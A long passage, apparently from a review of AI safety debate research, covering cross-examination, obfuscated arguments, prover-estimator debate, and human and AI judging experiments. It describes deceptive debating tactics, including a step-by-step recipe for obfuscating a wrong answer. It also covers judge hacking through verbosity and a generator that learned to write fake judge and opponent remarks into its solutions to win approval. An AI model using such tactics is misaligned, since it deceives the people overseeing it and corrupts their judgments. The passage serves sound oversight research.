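The picture doesn't settle the question, though. The forum poster had read the book's version and found it reasonable, but still believed the level would fall because of the argument about the weight of the air. He asked for an answer in words rather than "imagine this" statements. A judge who already has a rival theory may need to be told where it goes wrong, and a picture that avoids the disputed term doesn't show this. The deceptive debater can use pictures too. For example, a leaking boat settles lower as it fills, and it is easy to imagine the harbour rising around it.

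### Questioning an earlier copy

The team's answer to ambiguity was cross-examination. It works like this in the iceberg debate:

1. The deceptive debater writes the argument, and the experimenters save a copy of the debater at that moment.
2. The honest debater asks the copy, in at most 200 characters, whether "displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice.
3. The copy answers, also in at most 200 characters. It doesn't know which claim the honest debater is going to attack, so it cannot choose the meaning that will be convenient later.
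4. The honest debater may repeat the question, perhaps ten times, and chooses which answer to show the judge.
5. The honest debater then decides what to attack.

| The copy's usual answer | The honest debater's next move |
|---|---|
| Only the ice | Accept that displacement increases, and deny that the water must spill |
| The ice and the air | Deny that displacement increases, since the air does not sink but escapes |
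| A refusal, or "neither" | Rephrase the question, then show the judge the evasive answers |

If the copy's answers contradict each other, the honest debater can show them to the judge. A debater who refuses to say whether a claim is true will struggle to rely on it later, because the opponent can quote the refusal. The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so it doesn't use up the judge's ten minutes.

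Cross-examination also fixes a problem with halving an argument until one small step is left. Halving is easy for the parity of ten bits, because the halfway point is a single fact. In a long computation, the halfway point may be a machine state too big for the judge to read. A vague description of that state can be read one way to fit the first half of the computation and another way to fit the second. With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask an earlier copy of the opponent for any single digit of the state to find out which half contains the error. In the mathematical model, this enlarges the class of problems that debate can solve.

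The human version only approximated the method, because people can't be copied. The team asked debaters to play in good faith. If a debater's answer surprised the opponent, both went back to the earlier round, fixed the answer and replayed the debate from there. The team also designed a game for pairs, in which a partner who had left the room would answer from notes, but hadn't tested it. AI systems can be copied exactly, and Barnes told Filan that this had made the method feel a lot more promising. But the team worried about training, because the rule rewards a debater for being unpredictable to its opponent and predictable to its own copies, even though all of them are the same model. They suspected that such a game has no stable solution.

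Cross-examination gives the honest debater back some of what the character limit took away by establishing what the opponent meant, but it doesn't help the judge understand the subject. After the copy has said "only the ice", the honest debater still has to explain, in 250 characters, why more ice under water does not mean a higher level.

### A short argument that could not decide the debate

A question about water squirting from two pipes exposed a different weakness. Barnes, who was playing both debaters, believed that without friction both pipes must squirt equally far, because otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. As the deceptive debater, she had to argue that one pipe squirts farther, so she used Bernoulli's principle. Under this principle, pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, if no energy is lost. This seemed to imply that one pipe had higher pressure,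 which would make its water squirt farther.

The honest debater was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't say which step was at fault. Under the rules, an objection has to name a flaw in the opponent's argument. If nobody can name one, the judge assumes the argument is sound, so the deceptive debater wins or at least forces a draw.

The honest debater did have a short argument that a layperson can follow, since many people know that perpetual motion is impossible. Barnes and colleagues considered letting the judge choose it over the Bernoulli argument as simpler and more compelling, but decided against this because they wanted the outcome to depend on one very small claim. A judge who compares "the overall strength of two large arguments" has to rely on a general impression, and they doubted that this would work in subjects the judge doesn't understand.

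Their worry is reasonable. A deceptive debater can also produce a short, compelling case, and if the judge weighs whole cases by how convincing they feel, the debate again favors the more persuasive debater. But in this debate the decision hurt the honest debater. She had a sound reason for the right answer, and the judge could have understood it, but under the rules it couldn't settle the debate. She had to locate an error, and she didn't know where it was.

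### How one awkward case became a general problem

Over the following year, the researchers found that a deceptive debater could deliberately create the situation that arose in the pipe puzzle. Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*, from December 2020.

They illustrate it with a huge number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. A number that isn't prime must have a prime factor no larger than its square root. The deceptive debater, who says the number is prime, splits the range from 2 to the square root into two parts and claims that neither contains a factor. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to find the factor to say which. Every further split leaves them in the same position.

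A careful judge might learn to distrust that particular argument. The researchers were more troubled by a recipe that seemed to work for every physics question they had studied:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
2. Find a related claim that is probably true if your answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if your answer is wrong. It should also be strong enough to support your answer if the judge accepts it.
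3. Argue that this claim is true and that it implies your answer.
4. Do the same for each part of the argument.

If the claim in step 2 is false, the flaw is there; otherwise, it is in the step from the claim to the answer. The deceptive debater doesn't need to know which. In a version that uses formal logic, each round doubles the number of steps, and exactly one is false. After ten rounds, guessing at every split gives a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the false step.

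The judge can't simply reject long arguments, because honest ones grow long too. Barnes and Christiano laid out partial honest arguments for some of the same puzzles, and these had around 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out. When a debate narrowed to a single step, the two debaters might differ only over whether it was certain or 96% likely, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure to favour the honest one. Whether the long argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says it probably contains no error and another who says it probably does.

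An expert's real reasons are often much shorter than a step-by-step argument, because the expert uses concepts that compress the argument or relies on intuition. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in many more answers than they can defend to a layperson step by step in a reasonable time. In a comment on the post, Barnes gives the example of an expert who has solved many physics problems and feels that the opponent's approach to this one will get messy.

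More room for explanation would only partly help with this, because the honest debater may be unable to explain where the error is. The same trick works in free text, though the deceptive debater needs it less there. But free text would at least have let the honest debater in the pipes case make the perpetual motion argument to the judge.

### Answering with probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules under which an honest debater can beat an obfuscated argument without finding its flaw. One debater, the prover, defends an answer and breaks it into parts. The other, the estimator, only says how likely each part is to be true.

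1. The prover states an answer, and the estimator gives the probability that it is right.
2. The prover splits the answer into a few subclaims that together would establish it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. The prover picks a subclaim on which the estimator's number seems wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
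5. That subclaim takes the place of the answer, and the process repeats until the claim is small enough for the judge to decide directly.

After each split, the score depends on the difference between the estimator's number for a claim and the number implied by its numbers for the parts. The prover gains this difference if it named the right direction and loses it otherwise. In the last round, the judge's verdict replaces the estimator's numbers. The stakes rise with each round, so an estimator that lies early and tells the truth later loses more when it switches than it gained by lying.

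Suppose the deceptive prover in the pipes debate splits the Bernoulli argument into five steps. The estimator is sure that the conclusion is wrong but can't tell which step fails. It gives each step an 80% chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false. The prover must show that one of these numbers is wrong. If the prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, the best it can do is pick a step and call 80% too low. It gains 0.2 the four times in five that the step is true and loses 0.8 the one time in five that it is false, so its average gain is zero. Splitting the step again doesn't help, because it only divides the same doubt among more steps.

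Barnes was in this position, confident that an error existed but with no idea where. That confidence was useless under the earlier rules, but here it is enough. The estimator also never has to explain its doubts to the judge.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can find such numbers without much more computation than the prover uses. Their bound on this computation grows about eightfold with each additional subclaim, so each split must have few subclaims. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each verdict. The estimator must also know roughly what the prover knows. If only the prover knew where the flaw was, the prover could point to a true step every time and score the difference. Irving noted in a discussion of the method that the two have to be the same model or similar ones.

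### The honest argument that is too delicate

A dishonest estimator can use the same trick against a sound argument by giving every step a slightly low probability and claiming that one of them must be false. To withstand this, the honest prover needs the kind of sturdy argument required by Li and colleagues' rules. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this sturdiness stability and measure it with a number, ρ. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes is at most ρ × ε, however the errors coincide. A lower ρ means a sturdier argument. They revised the definition in 2026 after finding an error in the original main theorem.

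They illustrate it with studies of a drug. Suppose that 80 of 120 studies find that the drug works, and the claim is that most studies do. At least 20 of the 80 would have to be wrong for the claim to fail. If an estimator gives each of the 80 a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that 20 are wrong together is at most 20%, four times the doubt about each study, so ρ is 4. Suppose instead that an argument has 20 steps that must all hold. If an estimator gives each step a 5% chance of failing, it can claim that exactly one step always fails, though not always the same one. The argument then fails 100% of the time, 20 times the doubt about each step, so ρ is 20.

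The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal also depends on ρ, growing roughly as ρ raised to the number of rounds. With five rounds, training would need on the order of 1,000 debates for the drug argument and 3 million for the 20-step chain.

If the honest prover has only delicate arguments, it loses on average even though its answer is right. An honest estimator can still defeat a deceptive prover with or without stability, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues say they need stability for usefulness, not safety. The restriction still puts only the honest side at a disadvantage. They defend it much as Li and colleagues defend their ban on fragile arguments, by pointing to the imprecision of human judgment. For mathematics, where every step has to hold, they suggest that a computer could check the proofs instead.

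In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a shorter account of the method, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) add that a stable argument always exists when enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. They leave open how often such evidence exists and whether a judge could tell that it is independent.

In the discussion below their post, Barnes praised the mathematics but said it should not change anyone's view much on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She did not think the method solved her original examples. Nobody had doubted that a judge could be safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty was doing this without also throwing out honest arguments that are long and delicate.

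She also conceded that the honest debaters in her experiments might have used the wrong tactics, and could perhaps have built stronger arguments from independent lines of evidence. The iceberg question allows this, since the weight argument and the picture of the hole support the same answer in different ways. So does the pipes question, where the impossibility of perpetual motion doesn't depend on Bernoulli's principle. An honest debater who wants several independent arguments for one answer can use the kind of short, intuitive argument that the 2019 team had decided not to rely on.

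Tests with real models have not yet got far enough to settle any of this. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models as prover and estimator on questions about long passages of text, with larger commercial models as the judge. They trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities and the prover to win rewards. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the prover hardly changed during training. Larger versions, with up to 8 billion parameters, did no better. In a sample debate, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities close to 50% each time even though it had access to the passage.

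Guan and Hou blame the failure on a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training can teach a model. A simpler explanation, that the models were too weak to split a claim sensibly or judge the pieces, fits their results equally well. They say the failure does not refute the method. Their debates were shallow and contained no deliberately hidden flaws, so they did not test whether an estimator's doubts can defeat an obfuscated argument.

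## Quotations with and without arguments: the reading-comprehension debates

In a debate about a story, debaters can give the judge quotations as well as reasoning. Researchers can therefore measure what arguments add by running the same debate with quotations alone and with quotations plus arguments. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) came closest to testing a ban this way in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, although their aim was to find out whether arguments for two rival answers help someone who has no time to read the whole text.

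### Ninety seconds with a story

Their questions came from a draft of QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question they kept the correct answer and one tempting wrong answer. A wrong answer counted as tempting if at least three of five hurried readers had picked it, or if more than half of the readers who had read the whole text had called it the most tempting wrong answer. Some met both tests.

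Fourteen freelance writers, selected from 112 applicants, read the stories. For each question, a writer defended one of the two answers in at most 500 characters and chose one to three supporting snippets from the story, each at most 250 characters long. When a judge sided with a writer's argument, the writer earned a bonus of 10 cents if the answer was correct and 50 cents if it was wrong, since wrong answers are harder to defend. The published collection has 2,944 arguments about 112 stories, half of them for correct answers.

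The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers. They read the question and the two answers, then started a 90-second timer. All of them could open the story. Some had only the story, some also saw the snippets for both answers, and some saw the snippets and the written arguments. Clicking a snippet took the judge to its place in the story. Three workers judged each question in each version, and nobody judged the same question in two versions.

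One question asks what showed that a space pilot named Si was humble. The correct answer is that he didn't expect people in an exclusive bar to treat him as a celebrity. The wrong answer is his behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted the narrator's remark that Si would have preferred a more tangible reward. On its own, the remark makes it sound as if Si would rather have had the money, but the argument presents it as evidence that he cared nothing for prestige. The writer defending the correct answer quoted a moment when a woman notices Si's space pin and he answers awkwardly. That doesn't obviously show humility either without the argument, which explains that he is playing down his fame.

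Judges did worst with the story alone and best with the story and snippets. Those who also saw the arguments came in between. Parrish and colleagues give exact figures according to how the wrong answer had qualified:

| Why the wrong answer qualified | Story alone | Story and snippets | Story, snippets and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| It met both tests (about half of the questions) | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
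| Only hurried readers often picked it | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Only readers of the whole story found it the most tempting | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

Snippets raised accuracy by 3.8 to 9.8 points, and adding arguments then lowered it by 1.6 to 4.6 points. The first row is based on roughly 2,200 judgments per version, so a drop of 1.6 points could easily be chance. Parrish and colleagues conclude only that the arguments had no clear effect. Still, accuracy fell with arguments in all three rows, and it fell most where the wrong answer tempted people who knew the whole story.

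### Why the arguments did so little

Parrish and colleagues surveyed 91 of the judges afterwards. Fifty-one said they had used the arguments. Another 21 had ignored them from the start or given up on them after finding them too misleading, and the remaining answers were unclear. Judges who reported reading the snippets were significantly more accurate than those who didn't, but reading the arguments made no significant difference.

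The time judges took suggests that many didn't read the arguments closely. Two full-length arguments total about 170 words, which takes most people more than half a minute to read, but the median judge spent 57 seconds with the arguments and 54 seconds without them. Judges either skimmed the arguments or read less of the story to make time for them. Longer time limits in a pilot study made little difference.

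A judge who knows that one side is misleading can reasonably ignore every argument, but then the honest debater loses the chance to explain anything. Allowing arguments doesn't help the honest side much if the judge has learned to skip them.

Judges were slightly more likely to choose an answer when the argument for it was longer, by about 1.2 percentage points for every 10 extra words. Arguments for correct and wrong answers were about equally long, so neither side gained from this overall. But an AI debater in training would learn to write longer arguments, which is one reason later experimenters set word limits.

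Each additional quoted snippet also made judges 2.8 points more likely to choose the answer it supported when they saw no arguments, and 4.2 points more likely when they did. Some of this may be sound judgment, since more snippets can mean more evidence. But if judges reward the number of quotations itself, a deceptive debater limited to quotations could still win votes for a wrong answer by quoting more.

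### What the result says about a ban

This result is encouraging for defenders of restriction. Judges did better with the snippets alone, while the arguments gave deceptive writers room to reinterpret the text and took up the judges' time without making them more accurate.

However, the result may not carry over to the questions for which people want debate. The judges could click on a snippet to see the surrounding story, so a judge who wondered why Si's awkward reply mattered could read the scene in place of an explanation. A person supervising an AI system on a question beyond their expertise often has no such text, or couldn't understand it.

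The stories also required no new concepts. Anyone who can read them knows what humility is and only needs to find out what Si did. The argument against a ban concerns judges who lack the concepts the answer depends on, so this experiment provides little evidence about it.

The snippets are an imperfect guide to a real ban because the writers chose them to go with an argument. Under such a ban, both sides would look for quotations that make their point without help, and nobody knows which side would find more. The version without arguments also restricted both sides at once, so it cannot show how much each side lost.

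Finally, each writer worked without seeing the opposing argument, so the judges read two one-sided arguments with no rebuttal to either. Parrish and colleagues suspected that debate might need replies to work, and they tested this next.

### Adding a reply

In the follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), new writers wrote rebuttals to the existing arguments and supported them with further snippets. The judges were the better-performing half of a pilot group of 32. They had up to five minutes per judgment and could again open the story. They gave one verdict after the opening arguments and another after the rebuttals. They could also abstain, and in the second part of the experiment the payment rules made abstaining worthwhile unless they were at least 75% sure.

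One question asks about the main concern of an alien ship that has trapped some passengers. The correct answer is to deliver them unharmed to its masters. The wrong answer adds that the masters are bounty hunters, and its defender pointed out that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. The other side replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters. No quotation can show this, because a quotation shows only what a text contains. The honest debater had the same difficulty with blank spots in the pixel game. If the format allows bare claims as well as quotations, the honest debater can say that something is missing, and a judge with access to the story can check.

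After reading all the snippets, and in half of the cases all the arguments and replies, the judges answered as follows:

| Reward for abstaining | What judges saw besides the story | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Snippets | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Low | Snippets, arguments and replies | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| High | Snippets | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| High | Snippets, arguments and replies | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

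None of the differences between judging with and without arguments was statistically significant. The replies didn't help either. With the low reward for abstaining, 72.8% of verdicts were correct before the replies and 72.2% after.

Bad writing is unlikely to explain why the arguments did not help the judges. Parrish and colleagues rated a sample of the arguments and replies, and the average was above 7 out of 10. Those for the correct answer scored higher than those for the wrong one. With only 16 judges, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit or harm, but it rules out a large benefit from argued text for judges who can look things up.

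### When the judge cannot open the story

In 2023, Michael and colleagues let judges see only what the debaters wrote and quoted, not the story itself. They also left out questions that readers had said could be answered from one or two sentences of context, because a single quotation might have decided them. The remaining questions were therefore more likely to need an argument that connects several passages.

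A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, of which at most 250 could be quotations that the software marked as genuine. A consultant could write and quote twice as much per turn. The judge could ask questions and ended the session when ready, losing a little of their score for every extra round. Judges reached 84% accuracy with debate and 74% with consultancy. The debate figure is not far from the maximum, since Michael and colleagues estimated that even somebody who knew the story would reach only about 92.5% because some of the questions were ambiguous.

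They also counted how much of the text consisted of new quotations:

| Per round | Debate (both debaters together) | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Characters written | 1,319 | 1,004 |
| Characters of new quotation | 362 | 402 |
| Quotation as a share of the text | 27% | 40% |

Consultants relied more on quotations than debaters did, and their judges were less accurate. Their sessions lasted longer (4.0 rounds compared with 2.7) and revealed more of the story (5.8% compared with 3.5%). Michael and colleagues suggest that a consultant's claims carry little weight by themselves because nobody would contradict a false one. In a debate, a claim becomes more credible when the opponent fails to refute it, even without a supporting quotation.

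Judges reached better verdicts on less evidence, which is the strongest support from these experiments for the view that argued text helps a judge. But the comparison was with a single adviser who could also argue freely, so it shows what an opponent adds to argued text. The experiment had no version with two debaters and quotations alone, so it doesn't show what arguments add to quotations.

Michael and colleagues examined every debate in which the judge chose wrongly and recorded the causes, often more than one per debate. The honest debater had left out important evidence in 46% of these debates, and the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater in 38%. The deceptive debater played to a false intuition of the judge's in 29%, while rhetoric and style misled the judge in only 8%. A ban on persuasive devices would mostly address rhetoric and style, which caused few of the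 errors. Playing to a false intuition doesn't require eloquence, because a bare claim that fits what the judge already suspects may be enough.

Michael and colleagues attribute the difference from the 2022 results partly to access to the story. Judges who can skim a text may learn more from it than from the arguments, and so largely ignore the arguments. The open-ended length of the debates may also have mattered, because debaters who expect another round have more reason to avoid claims that an opponent can expose. Michael and colleagues recommend free text with evidence mixed in. When they replaced the human debaters with GPT-4, then the most capable model they could use, judges were about equally accurate with debate (78%) and consultancy (80%). The AI debaters quoted about a third as much new text per round as the human ones and often repeated themselves.

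### Verified quotations and AI debaters

By early 2024, Khan and colleagues had AI debaters that made better use of the text. The debaters put quotations between special tags, and a program checked each one against the story. The judge saw exact matches marked as verified and all other quotations marked as unverified, and was told to trust only the verified ones. A verified quotation is therefore the only part of a debater's speech that a judge can rely on without trusting the debater.

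Debates lasted three rounds and totaled at most 900 words. Consultants had 300 words per argument, twice the debaters' limit, so that judges in both conditions read about the same amount. The strongest debaters wrote 16 versions of each argument and submitted the one that another model rated most persuasive.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
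| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Much of the debaters' skill lay in choosing quotations. When people still chose the wrong answer after a debate, the most common reason was that the honest debater had made a weak case, usually because it had picked poor quotations. Debaters that won more often also used more verified quotations, and longer ones.

In an appendix, Khan and colleagues report a comparison that bears more directly on a ban. They limited debaters to quotations alone or arguments alone and compared both with the usual mixture, using copies of GPT-4-Turbo as debaters and judge. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone, and the order was the same with a single consultant. They conclude that any free text helps the side that is wrong, but they kept arguments in their main experiments because people find a debate with arguments more natural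 to read.

This supports the 2022 finding and removes one of its weaknesses, since the judge could not open the story. Together, the two experiments are the strongest evidence for restriction on questions of this kind. But the order of the results doesn't prove Khan and colleagues' assumption that free text helped the deceptive debater more. The honest debater might have used its words badly, for instance by claiming more than its quotations showed. Only a test that restricts one debater at a time could distinguish these explanations.

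The judge in this comparison was also an AI model, and AI judges have quirks that people may not share. Khan and colleagues found that theirs favoured longer arguments even when these were worse, and sometimes believed quotations marked as unverified. The preference for length could explain part of the harm from free text. Michael and colleagues had also raised the concern that a language model may have read these public-domain stories during training. The AI judges did no better than chance when they saw only the question, so they couldn't recall the answer from that alone. But an exact quotation might help a model recall the story in a way that the question doesn't. If so, quotations alone would look better with an AI judge than with a person who has never read the story.

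Neither experiment included the format that defenders of a ban usually have in mind, which allows short factual claims as well as quotations. In that format, a debater could say that no bounty hunters appear in the story but could not explain why that matters.

Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a debater defending a wrong answer could make up a different story in which that answer is right, and the judge could not tell. They expect useful debates to rest on checkable evidence, such as trusted sources or data, and they note that some of what a strong model knows may have no source to cite. In a debate about a mathematical argument there may be nothing to quote, and in fact-checking the judge may need help to see what a passage proves.

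### What has happened since

These early experiments used AI debaters from 2023 and early 2024. Researchers have since asked whether debate's success with stories hidden from the judge extends to other kinds of question, and Carro and colleagues review this later work. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that when debaters have no text that the judge lacks, debate does not consistently beat having the judge answer the question alone. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal reported in 2026 that it helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

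Researchers have also begun to train models by having them debate copies of themselves. According to the same review, this training made judges more accurate. With a weaker AI model as the judge, it raised accuracy in mathematical reasoning but also led to judge hacking. Neither development reverses the finding on quotations, but both limit how far it applies, since a judge who hasn't read a story lacks only information, which quotations can supply.

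### Judges who already have an opinion

QuALITY's stories are also unusual in that judges have no opinion about them beforehand. In the debates Michael and colleagues ran, 91% of judges started out between 45% and 55% sure of either answer. But the main worry about a ban concerns judges who start with a wrong belief. Carro and colleagues studied such judges in work published in October 2026.

Their debates covered ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and 3D printing of organs, with ten narrower questions about each. For every question, the researchers wrote one true statement and one false but plausible one. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended these statements in three rounds of at most 100 words per turn. The debaters argued in free text, and no program checked their quotations.

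To control for prior beliefs, the researchers first asked each judge which of two general statements was true, for example that people have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. This split the judges into two roughly equal groups, one with a correct general belief and one with a wrong one. Each judge then chose between the two specific statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Nobody judged more than one debate.

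| Judges | Number | Correct before | Correct after | Changed to the correct answer | Changed to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, correct general belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% | 12.8% | 4.3% |
| Debate, wrong general belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 28.9% | 4.4% |
| Consultancy, correct general belief | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% | 20.8% | 22.9% |
| Consultancy, wrong general belief | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% | 18.8% | 21.9% |

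Across the two debate groups, overall accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. After consultancy, accuracy was 48.8%, slightly lower than before, although those judges had become much more confident.

The debate group happened to start ten points below the consultancy group, and with so few people, the nine-point gap between their final scores could be chance. The changes of mind are better evidence. Of the 92 people who read a debate, 19 moved to the correct answer and 4 moved away from it. Of the 80 who questioned a consultant, 16 moved to the correct answer and 18 moved away. Guessing the second time would not produce a split as lopsided as 19 to 4.

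Most of that gain came from people with a wrong general belief, the group an honest debater most needs to reach. They were still wrong more often than right afterwards, and the change within this group is not statistically significant by itself. But when both debaters could argue freely, their arguments moved these people mostly towards the truth.

The same kind of debate affected AI judges differently. Five commercial models with no planted beliefs answered 85% to 93% of the questions correctly before reading anything, and only GPT-5.2 improved significantly after the debates, from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop may be due to chance. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than guessing.

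The researchers also instructed some AI judges to hold a wrong general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. The instructions told the model to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to give up that view if the debate offered strong enough reasons. A judge that didn't change its answer may have been following the first instruction.

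Carro and colleagues think that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The large commercial models probably knew most of the relevant facts from training, so they had little to gain. The smallest models may have been too weak to tell a good argument from a bad one. People who knew little about the subject but could weigh two cases gained the most from reading them.

Quotations alone did best in a comparison that used an AI judge, and that result may not carry over to human judges. If people and AI models respond differently to the same arguments, a rule that protects an AI judge may take away something a human judge needs. Developers who choose a format by testing it on AI judges, which is far cheaper than using human judges, would not notice the loss.

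The October study had no restricted version, so it doesn't show which part of the text people needed. In its debate about American policy on supersonic flight, the honest debater stated that the Concorde had entered commercial service in 1976 and that the United States had banned civil supersonic flights over its territory in 1973. A strict format would allow both of these bare claims. The honest debater then argued that the ban had held back a working market, which is an explanation, and a shaky one, since the ban came three years before the first commercial flight. The deceptive debater replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. A judge who had never heard of the Concorde might have changed their mind because of the first claim alone.

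## Word limits in debate training on mathematics

The AI debaters in the reading experiments were not trained on the judge's verdicts. Training on those verdicts can lead to judge hacking, which Kenton and colleagues saw in training runs at Google DeepMind, published in August 2026. When the debater attacking a solution could write as much as it liked, it learned to win nearly every debate. A limit of 150 words or fewer prevented this. No other experiment gives better evidence for restricting debaters, though the researchers also describe what they think are the limit's drawbacks.

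### One model in two roles

In this design, a single AI model plays both debaters. As the generator, it writes a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem, with a final answer. As the critic, it writes an attack on that solution. A smaller model then judges whether the final answer is correct. The debaters were a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not updated during training. Working alone, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out test problems. The debaters started slightly below that level and soon passed it. Kenton and colleagues wanted the debaters to be stronger than the judge because they expect developers to use each generation of models to judge the next, stronger one.

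The judge votes eight times on each debate. The generator's reward is its share of the votes, and the critic gets the rest, so a generator with six votes earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Both can reason privately at any length before writing the text the judge sees. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers only to measure the effects of training.

They compared debate with two other ways of training the generator. In the first, the judge read the solution without any critique. In the second, a program checked the final answer against the correct one, which gives a rough upper limit on what a judge could achieve.

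After training, developers would keep the generator's solutions and discard the critic. Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. They accept that it may lie, as long as the generator learns to give correct answers, so they see a limit on the critic as a problem only if it makes the generator worse.

### How critics won without better arguments

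In preliminary runs the critic had no word limit. Its critiques grew much longer, it soon won on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues attribute the critic's wins to the judge's verbosity bias, a preference for longer arguments that Khan and colleagues also saw in their AI judge.

The reward explains why the critic came to rely on length. The critic earns more whenever the judge rejects a solution, even if the solution is right. It also moves second, so it can fit its attack to what the generator has written, while the generator has to prepare for any attack. A sound objection applies to one solution, so the critic needs a new one for each problem. Length helps the critic on every problem, so training reinforces it much more often.

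Another of the researchers' experiments supports this explanation, although it had no critic. They trained generators on only a fifth of the problems. Generators rewarded for verified answers did much worse on new problems than on those they had trained on, while those rewarded for the judge's approval did only slightly worse. Kenton and colleagues conclude that learning to convince a judge generalises more easily than learning to solve mathematics problems, perhaps because the judge makes the same errors on all kinds of questions.

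A critic that always wins is bad for the generator because the generator learns from the difference between the rewards for right and wrong solutions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge accepts 80% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones when the critic argues at moderate length. If the critic writes so much that the odds of acceptance fall fifty-fold for both kinds, the judge accepts about 7% of right solutions and 1% of wrong ones, and the difference shrinks from 50 points to less than 7. If the votes are independent, more than half of the right solutions then get none of the eight votes, so they get the same reward as a wrong solution with no votes.

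### The limit and its results

The researchers set limits of 50, 100 and 150 words in different runs. They told the critic in its prompt not to exceed the limit, and deducted some reward for every extra word. The limit also applied to the generator's reply, in runs that had one, but not to the solution or to private reasoning.

| What the generator's reward depended on | Peak accuracy on new problems | Lower end of the 95% interval |
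|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdict on the solution alone | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge's verdict after a limited critique | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Known correct answer | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the solution-only judge and the answer key (2.1 of 4.7 points). Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate really has the higher peak at 99.87%, but warn that this is overconfident. They treated several attempts at the same problem as independent, although an easy problem tends to produce several right answers.

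The researchers attach more importance to what happened after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the judge's approval of the solutions kept rising while their accuracy fell. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, dropped steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one. Accuracy with a critic also stayed near its peak. On a task with no answer key, a developer can't see when accuracy has peaked and stop training there, so a lasting plateau matters more than two extra points at the peak.

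Without a critic, the generator learned to write comments into its solutions in the voice of the judge or of an opponent. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. In one problem, a boss puts nine letters, numbered in order, on top of a pile during the day, and a secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch letter 8 is done, and the question is in how many different orders the remaining letters might be typed. The generator's solution counts 2⁷ = 128 possibilities because each of letters 1 to 7 is either done or still in the pile, and it assumes that letter 9 always comes first after lunch. It then adds invented remarks in which the opponent finds no flaws and the judge finds the logic clean, and the real judge agreed.

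The correct answer is 704. If k of the first seven letters are left, letter 9 can come in any of k + 1 places among them, or the secretary may have typed it before lunch. That gives k + 2 orders for each set of leftover letters, which adds up to 704 over all the sets. There was no critic in this run, but one could have exposed the mistake in 24 words:

> Letter 9 need not come first. The secretary may have typed it already, or it may arrive after some of the others are gone.

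The critic only has to show that the solution missed some of the orders, which it can do without deriving 704. The judge can confirm this by thinking of a missed order.

### Fifty words or a hundred and fifty

Kenton and colleagues say that the runs with different word limits had similar training curves and similar peak accuracy. They therefore pooled these runs with a fourth that used a different critic prompt, and they do not report accuracy separately for each limit.

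The 150-word run didn't produce a noticeably better generator than the 50-word run. One would expect it to if critics often had a sound objection that took more than 50 words to make, so this is mild evidence that a tight limit does little harm on problems of this kind. But there was only one run at each limit, and ordinary variation between runs could easily hide a difference of a point. Critics also became more aggressive at 150 words, used bold type and emphatic language, and sometimes dominated the debate. The benefit of better explanations and the harm from more effective bluster could have cancelled each other out.

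The researchers tested nothing between 150 words and no limit, so nobody knows how long critiques can get before the critic starts to overwhelm this judge. A stronger judge might tolerate much longer critiques.

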